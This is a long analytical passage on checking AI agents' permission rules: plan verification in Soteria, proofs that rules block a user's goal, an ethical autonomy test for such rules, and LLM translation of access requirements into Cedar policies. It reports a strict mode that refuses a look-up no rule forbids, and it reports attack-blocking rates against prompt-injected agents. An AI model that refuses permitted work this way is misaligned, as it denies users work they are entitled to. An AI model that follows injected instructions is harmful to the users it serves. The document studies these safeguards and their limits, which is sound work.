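None of the three properties requires the task to succeed. A halting state counts as a proper end, so a plan that stops immediately and apologises would satisfy all of them. This is sensible for an airline, which wants the agent to refuse some cancellations, but it means a plan can pass verification even if the rules block the task.

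He and colleagues tested the system with four models on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 longer tasks with files and documents. The competing methods followed all the formalised rules on at most 93% of the tasks in any one benchmark. With Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model, the agent completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation under *Soteria*, compared with 56% under the best competitor. In retail, it completed 90.4%, compared with 46.5%. On the file tasks, it completed only 18.6%, compared with 11.6%. The airline tasks cost about $0.80 each with Opus, compared with $0.32 without safeguards.

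The proofs' contribution to this result is less clear. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 44% of the time with an unverified plan and committed 13 violations. Adding Dafny raised success to 46% and reduced violations to 10. With Gemini 3 Flash, success stayed at 32%. The violations disappeared only when the researchers added the gate, which also raised success to about 60% for both models. The researchers added the components one after another and never ran the gate without the proofs, so the experiment doesn't show what the proofs contribute once a gate is in place. The full system clearly works, but this is weaker support for checking plans in advance than the headline result suggests.

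The guarantees hold only if the tools behave as their contracts describe, the plans contain no loops, and people write the rules correctly. Writing and checking the rules took a few hours per benchmark, and the researchers corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

### Four verdicts

*Soteria* is built to approve or reject a plan, which is enough for running an agent safely. A household that wants to know whether its rules block a declared plan needs a more detailed answer. A checker can get one by searching both for runs that finish the task without breaking a rule and for runs that break one.

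| Is there a run that finishes the task and complies? | Is there a run that breaks a rule? | Verdict | In the household |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | Every run complies. | Pay the $320 fee, on a day without other payments. |
| yes | yes | Some run complies. | Get the receipts to the accountant, by email or through the portal. |
| no | either | No run complies. | Make both payments today. |
| the solver can't tell | either | Undecided. | Any of these, if the solver runs out of time. |

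The run has to finish the task, because otherwise doing nothing would count as complying. A run that finishes the task without breaking a rule is called a witness. It proves that the rules don't block the plan, and the agent can follow it. One witness is enough, even if the solver then can't determine whether other runs break a rule.

Only a result of "no run complies" means the plan is blocked. An "undecided" result leaves the question open, as it does for a single request. He and colleagues warn that the theorem provers behind Dafny handle only a limited range of formulas and may not complete a proof.

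A rejected plan can fall under any of the last three verdicts. Dafny has to prove that every run complies, so it rejects a plan if even one branch breaks the rules or if the proof is too hard to find. For the household's receipts, it rejects a plan that lets the agent choose freely between email and the portal, because the agent might choose email. With the email branch deleted, the proof succeeds under the same rules.

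In the experiments on airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini had eight retries each time it had to write a plan. When it wrote each plan from scratch, 38 of 60 attempts ended with a verified plan, compared with 65 of 68 when it could use a library of ready-made, verified sub-plans for standard procedures. The tasks and rules were the same in both cases, so most of the 22 failures without the library came from how the model wrote its plans, not from the airline's policy ruling out what the customer wanted.

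### Blocked steps and a blocked goal

Whether the rules block a declared plan also depends on how specifically the user states it. The household's rules block the step "Email the receipts to the accountant" but not the goal "Get the receipts to the accountant," because they allow the portal. If the user mentioned email only because it came to mind first, reporting the plan as blocked would be correct but unhelpful. If the accountant can't open the portal, the choice of email matters and the plan should be reported as blocked.

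A checker can show that the rules don't block a goal by finding one permitted plan that reaches it, but to show that the goal is blocked, it has to rule out every plan that could reach it, including plans nobody has thought of.

Sometimes a short argument covers every possible run. The household's rules keep the day's total at or below $500, but paying both bills in full brings it to at least $560. So no run that obeys the rules can pay both bills in full, regardless of the order, the number of instalments or what else the agent does in between. Arguments like this rely on a condition that stays true throughout every permitted run and contradicts the goal.

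If no such argument turns up, a program can search for a plan that reaches the goal. Suppose the model of the household has N states, and each state records whatever history the rules depend on. If a plan visits some state twice, we can cut the steps between the two visits and the plan will still reach the goal. Any reachable goal can therefore be reached in at most N − 1 steps, so a search that covers every plan up to that length and finds none that works proves that the goal is blocked. A search that stops at ten steps without finding a plan shows only that no plan of ten steps or fewer works, which may be all that a household cares about.

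*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) presents a planner that considers all plans for a set of goals, including those that break rules, and proves that the program finds exactly the plans that its definitions allow. The planner adds up the value of the goals that a plan achieves, subtracts a penalty for each violation and recommends the plans with the highest score. In the paper's example, an agent helps to organise the response to an earthquake. Setting up a camp for survivors is worth 18 points and requires a shelter, which takes 4 units of time to build. A rule forbids building a shelter within 3 units of detecting a shock, with a penalty of 5 points. A plan that breaks this rule to set up the camp still scores 13.

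A checker would instead discard every plan that violates a rule and check whether any remaining plan reaches the goal. The answer depends on time, as it did with the household's payments. If the rule prevents building from starting for 3 units after a shock, the shelter can't be ready until about 7 units after it. The rule therefore blocks a camp that survivors need within 6 units, but only delays one that can wait. To use this planner, the household would also have to write its default deny as explicit prohibitions, because Shams and colleagues assume that anything no rule forbids is permitted.

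A refusal during a run is even weaker evidence that the rules block the user's goal than a rejected plan is. *Soteria* has a strict mode in which the agent may make only the calls in its verified plan. In one example, a user asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another. The strict mode refuses the look-up because the plan doesn't include it, although no rule forbids it. The normal mode allows the look-up because the agent may leave its plan as long as it keeps to the rules.

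A complete search covers only what its model includes, just as a proof about single requests covers only what its schema includes. If the model omits the portal, the search will wrongly report that the receipts can't reach the accountant. This risk is greatest for agents with open-ended tools such as a command line, which matters for the coding tasks in a later section. The household's rules also bind only the agent, so the checker has proved only that the agent can't pay both bills today. The user can still open a banking app and pay the $240 by hand.

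## When blocking a plan violates the user's autonomy

A solver can prove that the $500 limit stops the household's agent from paying both bills today, but the proof doesn't show that the limit is wrong. Limits are meant to stop some payments, and whoever set this one may have intended it for a day like today. We need an ethical test as well as a logical one to judge the rule.

John Hooker, Tae Wan Kim and Thomas Donaldson have developed such a test in several papers on machine ethics, the study of how to build ethical principles into machines. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim set out to replace an earlier system that scored each option on several duties. Overriding a patient's wishes could subtract 2 points, for example, and making the patient more comfortable could add 1. They object that such weights can't stay fixed. Suppose a company could please 10,000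 shareholders by getting an innocent manager sent to prison. If pleasing each shareholder adds 1 point, violating her autonomy would have to subtract 10,001 points to rule this out, but only 2 if there were a single shareholder, although the company does her the same wrong. Hooker and Kim prefer a test of consistency, which a plan either passes or fails.

### Action plans

The test applies to action plans. An action plan, written C ⇒ A, states that a person will do A when reasons C apply. The arrow means that the person takes C to justify A, not that C logically implies A. A shoplifter's action plan might be "If I would like a new watch and can get away with stealing one, I will steal it." A declared plan lists steps and usually leaves out the reasons, so it isn't yet an action plan.

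Hooker and Kim put three requirements on the reasons:

- Together they are sufficient, so the person has decided to do A whenever they all apply.
- Each is necessary, so the person won't necessarily do A if one of them is missing.
- They are as general as the person's real reasoning.

The last requirement stops people from using irrelevant detail to disguise their real reason. Suppose an ambulance driver who is late for a meeting with the boss turns on the siren to get through traffic. The driver would do the same when late to pick up the children from day care, so the real reason is "It is important to be on time", and the meeting doesn't belong in the action plan.

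### The argument for respecting autonomy

Suppose Ann stops Ben from carrying out an action plan, and her reasons are C. The argument that she acts wrongly goes like this:

1. People act for reasons, so Ann takes C to justify stopping Ben.
2. Whether reasons justify an act doesn't depend on who has them. Ann must therefore accept that C would justify anyone else in doing the same.
3. Ben could, at least conceivably, have the same reasons for stopping Ann.
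4. Ann is therefore endorsing interference with her own action plans in that case.
5. This is a contradiction, because she is deciding not to do what she has decided to do.
6. Contradictory reasons can't justify an act, so Ann has no coherent justification for stopping Ben.

The step from 4 to 5 is the weakest. Ann could make all her plans conditional, so that she will do A unless somebody with reasons C stops her. She could then accept the same treatment without contradicting herself, and Ben would still be blocked. The argument does not seem to protect him from people who don't mind interference.

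Hooker and Kim also give a version of the argument that doesn't depend on Ann's attitude. If everyone's reasons are valid for everyone, then all action plans together form one set of rules, which is rational only if no rule interferes with another. This closes the gap but requires a strong premise. Two people who bid for the same house have incompatible plans, yet few of us would call either of them irrational. I therefore don't treat the principle as proved.

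 What follows takes it as a plausible premise.

### The consistency condition

The principle forbids a person to adopt an action plan that they are rationally bound to believe is inconsistent with another person's ethical action plan, unless the other has given informed consent. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, define "consistent" exactly. Let Ann's action plan be C₁ ⇒ A₁ and Ben's C₂ ⇒ A₂. The two are consistent if at least one of these holds:

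- Ann can rationally believe that both acts, A₁ and A₂, are jointly possible.
- Ann can rationally believe that the reasons, C₁ and C₂, cannot both apply.

In symbols, the condition is

◇P(A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ ¬□P(C₁ ∧ C₂)

where P means "it is physically possible that", ◇ means "Ann can rationally believe that" and □ means "rationality requires Ann to believe that". The second half is there because two plans never collide if the occasions for them never coincide.

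In the standard example, Ben wants to catch a bus and starts to cross the street. Ann sees a car that he hasn't noticed and pulls him back. Their action plans are:

- **Ben:** If I want to catch a bus, the stop is across the street and no cars are approaching, I will cross.
- **Ann:** If cars are approaching and Ben is about to cross, I will stop him.

Ben can't cross while Ann holds him back, so the first half of the condition fails. But Ben's reasons for crossing include "no cars are approaching", and Ann's reasons for holding him back include "cars are approaching". These reasons can't both apply, so the second half holds and the plans are consistent. Ann has used force on Ben without violating his autonomy, because he never planned to cross in front of a car.

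Formula (11) in the 2019 preprint mistakenly gives C₃ (the bus stop) and not-C₃ as the contradictory pair. By the preprint's own definitions, the contradiction concerns C₄ (the approaching cars). The published version, *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021), has the correct formula.

If Ben's plan instead has no condition about cars, he will cross whatever is coming. His reasons and Ann's can then all apply at once, and she can see that they do. Both halves of the condition for respecting his autonomy fail, so pulling him back violates it unless his plan is itself unethical, even though Ann has seen and done exactly the same things as before. In their 2018 paper, Hooker and Kim reverse the verdict differently, by keeping Ben's condition about cars and having Ann grab him when the road is clear.

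### A rule as someone's action plan

Applying Hooker, Kim and Donaldson's test to the permission rules of AI agents is a modest extension of their work. They already test a care institution's policy on patients who refuse medication, and they treat a machine's rules as rules that its human programmer must be able to justify.

A permission rule then counts as the action plan of whoever set it. C is the rule's conditions, and A is the refusal, which the setter carries out through the gate. The setter's motives may be narrower than the rule, but the gate refuses whenever the written conditions are met, so those are the conditions to test.

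A solver can check much of the condition. If it finds a witness, the user can carry out the plan while the rule is in force, so the first half of the condition holds. If it proves that the rules block the plan, the first half fails, at least for a plan that only the agent can carry out. The solver can then help with the second half by checking whether the rule's conditions and the user's reasons can all be true together. Someone still has to confirm that any case it finds could really happen, because the condition concerns physical possibility.

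Rules that users set for themselves drop out at once, because Hooker and Kim define interference as something that happens between different people. Suppose, then, that the user's spouse wrote the ban on emailing tax files to outsiders. The household has since let the agent email the accountant, so only the ban stands in the way, and the receipts are in the tax folder. The user will be on a plane all day and has to rely on the agent. The verdict depends on what the user planned and how the spouse wrote the rule:

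| User's action plan | The gate refuses to email | Can both acts happen? | Can the reasons both apply? | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the accountant needs the receipts, get them there. | any tax file to an outsider | yes, through the portal | yes | respected |
| If the accountant needs the receipts and the portal is down, email them. | any tax file to an outsider | no | yes | violated |
| If the receipts show no bank details, email them. | tax files with bank details to an outsider | no | no | respected |
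| If the receipts show no bank details, email them. | any tax file to an outsider | no | yes | violated |

The third row matches the bus example. If one receipt shows an account number the user overlooked, the refusal stops an email the user never planned to send. The broader ban in the last row also stops the harmless receipts. A spouse who wants to prevent leaks without violating the user's autonomy should therefore write the narrower rule, although it requires a program that can find bank details in a file.

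If the user had stayed at home, the ban would pass in every row, because it applies only to the agent and the user could email the receipts themselves. The $500 limit would also pass, as long as the user could pay the second bill through a banking app.

Going against someone's wishes also doesn't always block an action plan. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) discusses a nursing-home patient who refuses her medication and doesn't want the robot that offered it to tell the staff. Telling them goes against her wishes, but it doesn't prevent her from doing anything. Similarly, a user who merely wants the agent to have fewer restrictions has no plan for the rules to block.

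### Adding and dropping conditions

Since one condition can reverse the verdict, both sides have a motive to choose conditions that favor them. Philosophers call a version of this problem the tailoring objection. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." Kant's test is whether everyone could act on a principle without defeating its purpose, and this principle passes because so few people are called John Doe. Singh lists the difficulty of deciding which circumstances are morally relevant as a limitation of the system. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, avoids this difficulty for now by leaving circumstances out of the principles.

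Ben's plan can't leave out circumstances, because his plan would then be only to cross the street, and anyone who pulled him away from a car would violate his autonomy. Hooker and Kim rely on their requirements for reasons. The generality requirement excludes irrelevant conditions such as "my name is John Doe", and the requirement that reasons be sufficient prevents people from omitting conditions they would insist on. If Ben would never step in front of a car, "no cars are approaching" is part of his plan even if he didn't mention it. These are the right requirements, but they concern what someone would do in other circumstances, which a checker can't determine from a declaration that may be incomplete.

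### Possible but unlikely

The first half of the condition is easy to satisfy because it requires only that both acts be possible. In another example from Kim and colleagues, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while a second car follows closely behind. If the driver brakes, the second car may crash into the first. Braking still respects the second driver's autonomy because a crash isn't certain, and Kim and colleagues say this holds even if a crash is likely. Failing to brake is sure to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, which violates the pedestrian's autonomy, so the driver should brake.

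This makes the test lenient towards ask rules. The household's agent must ask before it deletes the duplicate scans. If the spouse answers these requests and approves one in a thousand, the deletion remains possible and the rule passes. Hooker, Kim and Donaldson can reply that respect for autonomy is only one of three principles that an action plan must satisfy. Another, the utilitarian principle, requires a person to choose an act that they can rationally believe produces at least as much expected benefit overall as any other ethical act available. Expected benefit depends on probabilities, so an ask rule that almost always ends in refusal could fail this principle. But the objection would then be that the rule does too little good overall, while the user's complaint is that their own plans keep failing.

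Ignorance can also excuse the person who set the rule. A spouse who has never worked out what the ban blocks may rationally believe that the user's plan is still possible. A solver's proof that the ban blocks the plan removes this excuse, so checking a rule set can mean that the setter has to defend a rule that was innocent before.

### Unethical plans don't count

The principle protects only ethical action plans. Hooker and Kim argue that an unethical plan has no coherent reasons behind it, so stopping it does not interfere with a real action. Someone therefore has to judge which plans are unethical. Kim and colleagues count a plan as unethical if it fails the utilitarian principle, interferes with an ethical plan, or fails the generalization principle. A plan passes the generalization principle only if the person can rationally believe that it would still work if everyone with the same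 reasons acted on it. The shoplifter's plan fails because shops would lock up their watches if everybody stole them when they could.

Taken literally, the utilitarian part protects few plans. If uploading the receipts is slightly safer than emailing them, emailing produces less expected benefit, so the user's plan to email them is unethical and anyone may block it. Ben's plan to cross regardless of traffic is probably unethical too, which would make it acceptable to pull him back after all. But Hooker and Kim don't seem to apply the principle this strictly. In their 2019 article, a patient who plans to leave the nursing home while disoriented, despite the busy streets outside, is still protected as long as she has a coherent reason for taking the risk.

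The word "interferes" raises a further difficulty. The consistency condition treats the two acts alike, so if the spouse's ban is inconsistent with the user's email, the email is equally inconsistent with the ban, and each plan would make the other unethical. The 2018 paper avoids this by treating interference as one-way. Pulling Ben back interferes with his crossing, but his crossing doesn't interfere with pulling him back. Hooker and Kim don't analyse the concept of interference and assume that it is clear enough in practice. For permission rules it usually is, because the gate stops the email and not the reverse.

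Even when a plan is unethical, interference has to be narrow enough to leave ethical actions open. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, considers someone who is about to file a false tax return. Hiding the form doesn't violate that person's autonomy, though it may be wrong because it is deceptive. Tying the person up does, because it also prevents many ethical actions. A ban on emailing any tax file, adopted because one user once sent the accountant forged receipts, has the same fault on a smaller scale, since it also blocks honest emails. A checker can detect this fault by requiring the rules to allow at least the honest emails, which the ban does not.

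A solver can't decide which emails are honest, or what would happen if everyone forged receipts. In a position paper in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (Nerode and Liu 2024), Hooker proposes a separate system that evaluates such questions offline, using machine learning to determine the facts. Hooker works this out for the generalization principle and says only that similar treatments can be developed for autonomy. Until they are, a person has to judge, and it shouldn't be the person who set the rule.

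### Consent changes the plan

Informed consent adds a condition to the action plan of the person who gives it. In Hooker and Kim's example, a patient plans to travel next month but signs a release for surgery, knowing that complications could follow. The plan becomes "If there are no complications, I will travel." If complications keep the patient at home, the surgeon hasn't interfered with that plan.

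The care institution's policy shows how this affects a rule. A machine reports patients who don't take their medication on time, and those patients lose some privileges. Suppose the policy applies only to patients who have consented to it. It could conflict with two kinds of action plan:

- "If I have taken my medication and want to use my privileges, I will use them."
- "If I haven't taken my medication but never consented to the policy, and I want to use my privileges, I will use them."

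The first plan contradicts the policy's condition about medication, and the second contradicts its condition about consent, so the policy is consistent with both plans. If the institution reports patients without their consent, the policy conflicts with the second plan. Hooker and Kim conclude that the policy is then unethical if any patient has such a plan. This is a demanding standard for an employer whose rules cover thousands of people.

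Consent could also make the test too easy to pass. If accepting an agent's settings means consenting to every refusal they cause, then every plan the user makes includes the condition "unless the rules forbid it", and no rule can violate the user's autonomy. Hooker and Kim guard against this by requiring that patients understand the consequences, preferably through a conversation rather than a stack of papers, and that they have realistic alternatives to consenting. Few people who click through a settings page meet the first requirement, and even careful readers may miss how the rules combine. A checker can list the plans that a set of rules blocks, and seeing that list would help users give better informed consent.

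Hooker also recognises implied consent. A homeowner may tie up a burglar who is wrecking the house if the homeowner has to conclude that the burglar would do the same if their roles were reversed. By this reasoning, a user who has banned their spouse's agent from emailing tax files has little ground to object that the spouse's own ban violates the user's autonomy.

### When several people's plans clash

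So far, each rule has affected one known person. Someone who throws a bomb into a crowd doesn't know whose plans it will end, so the thrower can rationally believe that it will miss any particular person. Throwing the bomb wouldn't violate the principle as stated, so Hooker and Kim extend the principle to joint autonomy. The extended principle forbids an action plan if one is rationally bound to believe that it interferes with a set of other people's plans, taken together. Hooker adds that those plans must be ethical and compatible with one another.

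The makers of agents are in a similar position when they choose default settings. A company with a million customers can't know whose plan a default will block, but it can be sure the default will block somebody's. Under joint autonomy, that certainty is relevant to whether the default violates users' autonomy.

It also covers rules that allow each person's plan on its own but block the combination. Suppose a bank puts a $500 daily limit on the household's whole account, including payments made by hand. The user plans to pay the accountant's $320 fee today, and the spouse plans to pay $250 for a repair. Either payment fits within the limit, but together they come to $570. If the account holds $2,000, only the limit makes the two plans incompatible, and a bank that knows about both plans violates the couple's joint autonomy. If the account holds only $500, the plans are incompatible even without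 the limit, and the couple have to settle between themselves who pays first.

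## Turning a user's words into something a solver can check

Every check so far began with a formula already written. The second item on the household user's list was "Get them to the accountant." Before a solver can use this sentence, somebody has to decide that "them" refers to the receipts, which files count as receipts, and who the accountant is. Suppose the translation identifies the accountant by profession, so that an upload to any accountant satisfies the liveness check. If the rules allow uploads to a former accountant and to nobody else, the check passes even though the user's plan is blocked. The proof is correct for the formula, but the solver can't detect the mistranslation because it never receives the user's sentence.

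Language models make this kind of mistake when they write access rules. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes rules in which "the assigned nurse" became anyone with the role of nurse. Other rules lost a qualifier such as "for their team". In others, the model relied on default denial instead of writing an explicit prohibition, which may make no difference until somebody adds a permission that the prohibition should have overridden. Such rules can still compile and pass a style checker.

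The researchers gave Claude 372 requirements to translate. With a single prompt, it produced rules that passed every test for 15.3% of them. With a pipeline that first split each requirement into parts, such as who acts, what they do and under which conditions, it reached 50.3%. Much of the difference came from requirements for which the single prompt produced no code. On the 77 requirements that both methods attempted, the single prompt succeeded on 74% and the pipeline on 90.9%. The pipeline's score may be too high, because its tests come from the same split as its rules, so a misreading at that stage affects both.

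### From sentences to floors and ceilings

Vatsa and colleagues built AutoCedar, which they presented in July 2026, to settle what the words mean before a model writes any rules. Its input is a document of access requirements. A language model proposes the translation in small pieces, and a reviewer, who can be a person or a model, approves or rejects each piece. Their album example shows how this works. The musician's document opens with a sentence that contains no requirement, and the system treats the others as follows:

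| Sentence | What it contributes | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Requests not described here are denied. | Both lists of permissions are complete. | none |
| Band members may download any track. | one way to download | The user belongs to the band of the track's album. |
| The producer may also download any track. | a second way to download | The user is a producer. |
| No one may download a track under embargo. | a restriction on all downloads | The track isn't under embargo. |
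| Fans may stream a track once it is released. | the only way to stream | The user is a fan and the track is out. |

The model first proposes a vocabulary, which consists of the kinds of people and things that the rules will mention, with their attributes and actions. This choice limits what every later formula can express. A role label for band members, for example, would admit members of any band. In the actual run, the model instead linked each track to an album, each album to a band and each band to its members, so the condition could refer to the band of the specific album.

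Next, the model maps each sentence to the requests it concerns. For every action, the map lists the ways to get permission and the restrictions that apply to all of them. The word "also" in the producer's sentence matters here, because the sentence could add a second way to download or add a condition to the first way. Let b mean that the user is in the album's band, p that the user is the producer, and e that the track is under embargo. The two readings give different formulas:

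- second way: (b or p) and not e
- extra condition: b and p and not e

Under the second formula, only a band member who is also the producer can download anything. Most readers would choose the first, as the model did, but both are valid Cedar and a solver can't determine which one the user meant.

The map also records whether each list of ways is exhaustive or open. A sentence that lets band members download tracks leaves it unclear whether anyone else may. If the document doesn't settle this, AutoCedar asks the reviewer. The musician's document settles it by denying everything else, as the last line of the household's rule set does.

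The model then writes each requirement as a condition in Cedar. If the condition needs something that the vocabulary lacks, the model must propose an addition for the reviewer's approval. For example, the household's vocabulary would need a way to mark a file as a duplicate before the model could translate "Delete the duplicate scans". Automatic checks reject a condition that no request can meet or that every request meets. They can't detect a condition that is plausible but wrong, so the reviewer sees every condition in plain English beside the original sentence.

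A program now calculates the floors and ceilings from the approved pieces. Each way to get permission yields a floor, which combines its own conditions with the restrictions. If the list is exhaustive, the ceiling consists of all the floors joined by "or". For downloads, this gives:

- floor for band members: b and not e
- floor for the producer: p and not e
- ceiling: (b and not e) or (p and not e)

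The rules must therefore allow exactly these downloads. If the list were open, the only upper limit on what the rules could allow would be "not e", so a rule set that let every fan download the album after the embargo would pass.

A model writes the rules only after that. The solver tests them, and each failure goes back to the model with the counterexample, if there is one, and an instruction to tighten the rules if a ceiling failed or loosen them if a floor failed. In a run on requirements for conference software, the first draft failed a floor because it stopped a reviewer from reading a review they had submitted. The second draft passed all 79 checks. The checks stay fixed during this stage, so the model can't pass one by changing it.

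The difficult part is getting the floors right rather than running this repair loop, because joining the floors already gives a rule set that passes every check AutoCedar has calculated itself.

The method also works better for permissions than for goals, because AutoCedar doesn't calculate liveness checks. If it treated emailing and uploading the receipts as two permitted actions, each would get a floor, and the household's rules would fail the email floor even though uploading to the portal is enough. Someone would have to write the liveness check separately.

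### How often the checks match the intention

Vatsa and colleagues built CedarBench, a benchmark of 221 tasks. They adapted 79 from official Cedar examples and wrote the rest by hand to cover situations such as delegation and emergency access. AutoCedar produced a passing rule set for every task with either of two models. This is its most impressive score but the least informative about translation. Each task came with a vocabulary and a ready-made set of checks, so AutoCedar didn't have to work out what the checks should be. The benchmark does show that AutoCedar's feedback helps. On 100 of the tasks, one model passed 85 in a single attempt without seeing the checks, 94 with repeated attempts and the solver's ordinary messages, and all 100 with AutoCedar's directions.

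Another experiment started from ordinary language. A program compiled 200 structured specifications into reference policies, a language model rewrote the specifications as prose, and AutoCedar received the prose and the vocabulary. Its rules allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the rules directly. Three runs didn't finish. In the other 19 cases, the rules passed every check AutoCedar had calculated, but the checks were wrong. In 16 of these, the only fault was a floor that included requests the reference denies, which made the rules too loose.

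About one in ten of the rule sets that passed their checks was therefore wrong. The rate could well be higher for documents that people write themselves, because the prose in this experiment was unusually explicit.

The researchers also tested AutoCedar on existing requirements for course registration, conference management and health care, and this time it had to build the vocabulary as well. They derived 316 test requests from earlier annotations of the documents. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of them, and its rules decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided 109 of those correctly. If requests that a vocabulary can't express count as failures, AutoCedar scored 85% and direct generation scored 34%.

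Most of this gap comes from the health-care documents, where direct generation used categories so broad that it could describe most requests but lost the distinctions the decisions depended on. On the other two sets of documents, direct generation decided 58 of 64 expressible requests correctly.

For a household, missing vocabulary is less dangerous than a wrong translation if the checker reports the gap. If the vocabulary can't distinguish duplicates from other scans, the checker should tell the user that it can't check the deletion yet. Substituting "any scan" for "duplicates" would produce a definite answer about the wrong files.

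### Writing the rules in one attempt

AutoCedar needs a solver and several calls to a model. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested how well models write rules without that help. Their dataset, CedarInstruct, has 5,800 scenarios from 44 domains, with checks that AutoCedar generated using GPT-5.5. Each model received the requirement and vocabulary for 375 scenarios held out of training and had one attempt at each.

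| Model | Wrote valid Cedar | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training | 99.2% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after training | 99.7% | 48.0% |

A valid rule can still misstate the requirement it translates. For example, one requirement lets finance managers pay invoices only during business hours, and only with approval unless the manager is on the corporate network. A natural translation puts the network exception in a separate rule. If that rule omits the business hours, a manager on the network can pay invoices at midnight, even though the exception was meant to waive only the approval. Errors that made rules too loose were the most common kind. GPT-6 Astra failed 36% of the ceilings, compared with 20% of the floors and liveness checks.

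The two Qwen models are small enough for an organisation to run itself. They learned first from correct rule sets and then from counterexamples from their own failures. Counterexamples also help a model repair a particular answer. After the first stage of training, the smaller model passed every check in 42.9% of the scenarios. A second attempt raised this to 64% when the model was given the failed checks and counterexamples, and to 45.3% when it was told only that it had failed.

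These scores are not comparable with AutoCedar's 178 out of 200 (89%), because AutoCedar could revise its rules using the solver's feedback, while the scores in the table come from single attempts without feedback. The test cases also differ. On AutoCedar's 200 cases, a GPT-6 model that wrote the rules directly matched the reference 66% of the time, about twice GPT-6 Astra's score here.

The standard of correctness also differs. AutoCedar's rules had to match references that a program had compiled independently. CedarInstruct uses AutoCedar's checks as the standard, and Zhou and colleagues reviewed only a sample of them for faithfulness to the requirements. A model fails if it interprets an ambiguous requirement differently from AutoCedar, even if its interpretation is reasonable. One result suggests that this affects scores. GPT-5.5, which helped create the data, passed every check in 38.1%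 of the scenarios, more than the newer GPT-6 Astra, even though GPT-5.5 wrote valid Cedar only 83% of the time. The trained models may also have learned AutoCedar's way of interpreting requirements.

The two models did learn something more general, since they passed every check on 43.4% and 52.5% of the CedarBench tasks, which the researchers built separately. A fixed vocabulary helps far more. After further training on 1,024 cases from one invented organisation, the smaller model solved 243 of 256 new combinations of that organisation's rules. A household's vocabulary also changes little from week to week, but few households could supply a thousand verified examples for training.

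### Rules written for a single task

The system in *Sapien* (October 2026) translates each request directly into rules for that task. The language model that writes them receives only the request and descriptions of the tools, so a malicious email can't influence the initial rules. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first list the invoices, and may then pay only Acme and only an amount on the list. If the user refers to something the model can't know in advance, such as a to-do list on a web page, the model leaves a gap in the rules and fills it after the agent has fetched the page.

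Translation errors can cause tasks to fail if the rules are too tight and let attacks succeed if they are too loose. The researchers compared these policies with a simpler method, in which the model only lists the tools the agent may use. They ran both on 97 short tasks and 108 longer ones. For the attacks, they assumed the attacker fully controls the agent and checked whether the rules would still prevent the harm.

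| | List of tools | Full policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer short tasks completed than with no rules, out of 97 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 5 |
| Attacks ruled out on short tasks | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Attacks ruled out on longer tasks | 32% | 65% |

The ranges cover four models, but the last row comes from only one. On a subset of the longer tasks, agents under the full policies succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without rules.

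The attack figures reflect more than the quality of the translation. More than 80% of the attacks that remained possible depended on questions of meaning that fixed rules can't decide, such as whether a summary was honest. Policies looser than necessary accounted for only 1.8% of the remaining attacks on short tasks and 16% on longer ones. In a typical loose policy, the model specified the folder the agent could write to but not the file.

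The failed tasks show more clearly how mistranslation happens. The model writes the rules without access to the user's data, so one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the request, when the database contained "London Luxury". Refusals were rare on the short tasks, occurring in 20 runs, but 11 of those runs failed. The list of tools also caused failures. In one task, which involved a to-do list that arrived by email, the model withheld the tool for sending mail because the user hadn't asked to send any, but the to-do list required a reply.

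Vague requests produce broad rules. If the inbox contains messages from two people called Bob, the rule for "Reply to Bob" permits a reply to either, and one of them may be an attacker. The researchers suggest that a future version could ask the user which Bob to answer.

These policies are also harder to check in advance than Cedar rules, because their conditions can be arbitrary Python functions that the gate runs on the actual values as the agent works. This makes the rules more precise, but no solver can determine in every case whether they allow the task to finish. Such a policy also wouldn't be enough to answer the household's question, because a model given only the user's request has no information about the $500 limit.

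### What a reviewer can catch

In the album example, a language model acted as the reviewer and approved a doubtful vocabulary term. The condition for the producer was a yes-or-no label on the user, so the producer of any other album could download this one. The finished rules passed every check despite this fault, which a role label for band members also has. Vatsa and colleagues use the sentence about the producer to show how a correction would work. Only that sentence would go back for translation, the vocabulary would gain a link from each album to its producer, and the other approvals would stand.

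A model reviewer is therefore weak protection against a plausible misreading. Nobody has yet evaluated AutoCedar with people approving the pieces. The reviewers so far have been models, and they also approved the 19 faulty sets of checks. In a small study, 14 people compared finished rules from AutoCedar with rules from direct generation and chose AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers. This is evidence that its rules are better, but choosing between two rule sets is easier than finding the mistake in one.

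How the rules are presented to a reviewer makes a large difference. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, had language models explain AWS policies and predict which of 20 sample requests each policy would allow. Half of the requests should have been allowed, so guessing would score 50%. The reasoning models gave consistent explanations but correctly predicted only 59% to 68% of the outcomes. Newer models may do better, but a fluent explanation is poor evidence that a model can predict what the rules allow.

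A tool for human reviewers computes which files a policy makes accessible, then has a language model shorten the description. The tool discards the short version if it differs too much from the computed set. With these descriptions, people's accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change rose from 39% to 93%.

A second translation can expose mistakes that a review of the first would miss. In *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a model translates the same part of a manual twice, once into checks on an agent's actions and once into a description of which actions are possible in each state. A solver then searches for sequences of up to 16 actions on which the two disagree. A language model proposes repairs, and a person can settle the cases that remain. Without that human step, 285 of 703 generated test cases made it into the final benchmark.

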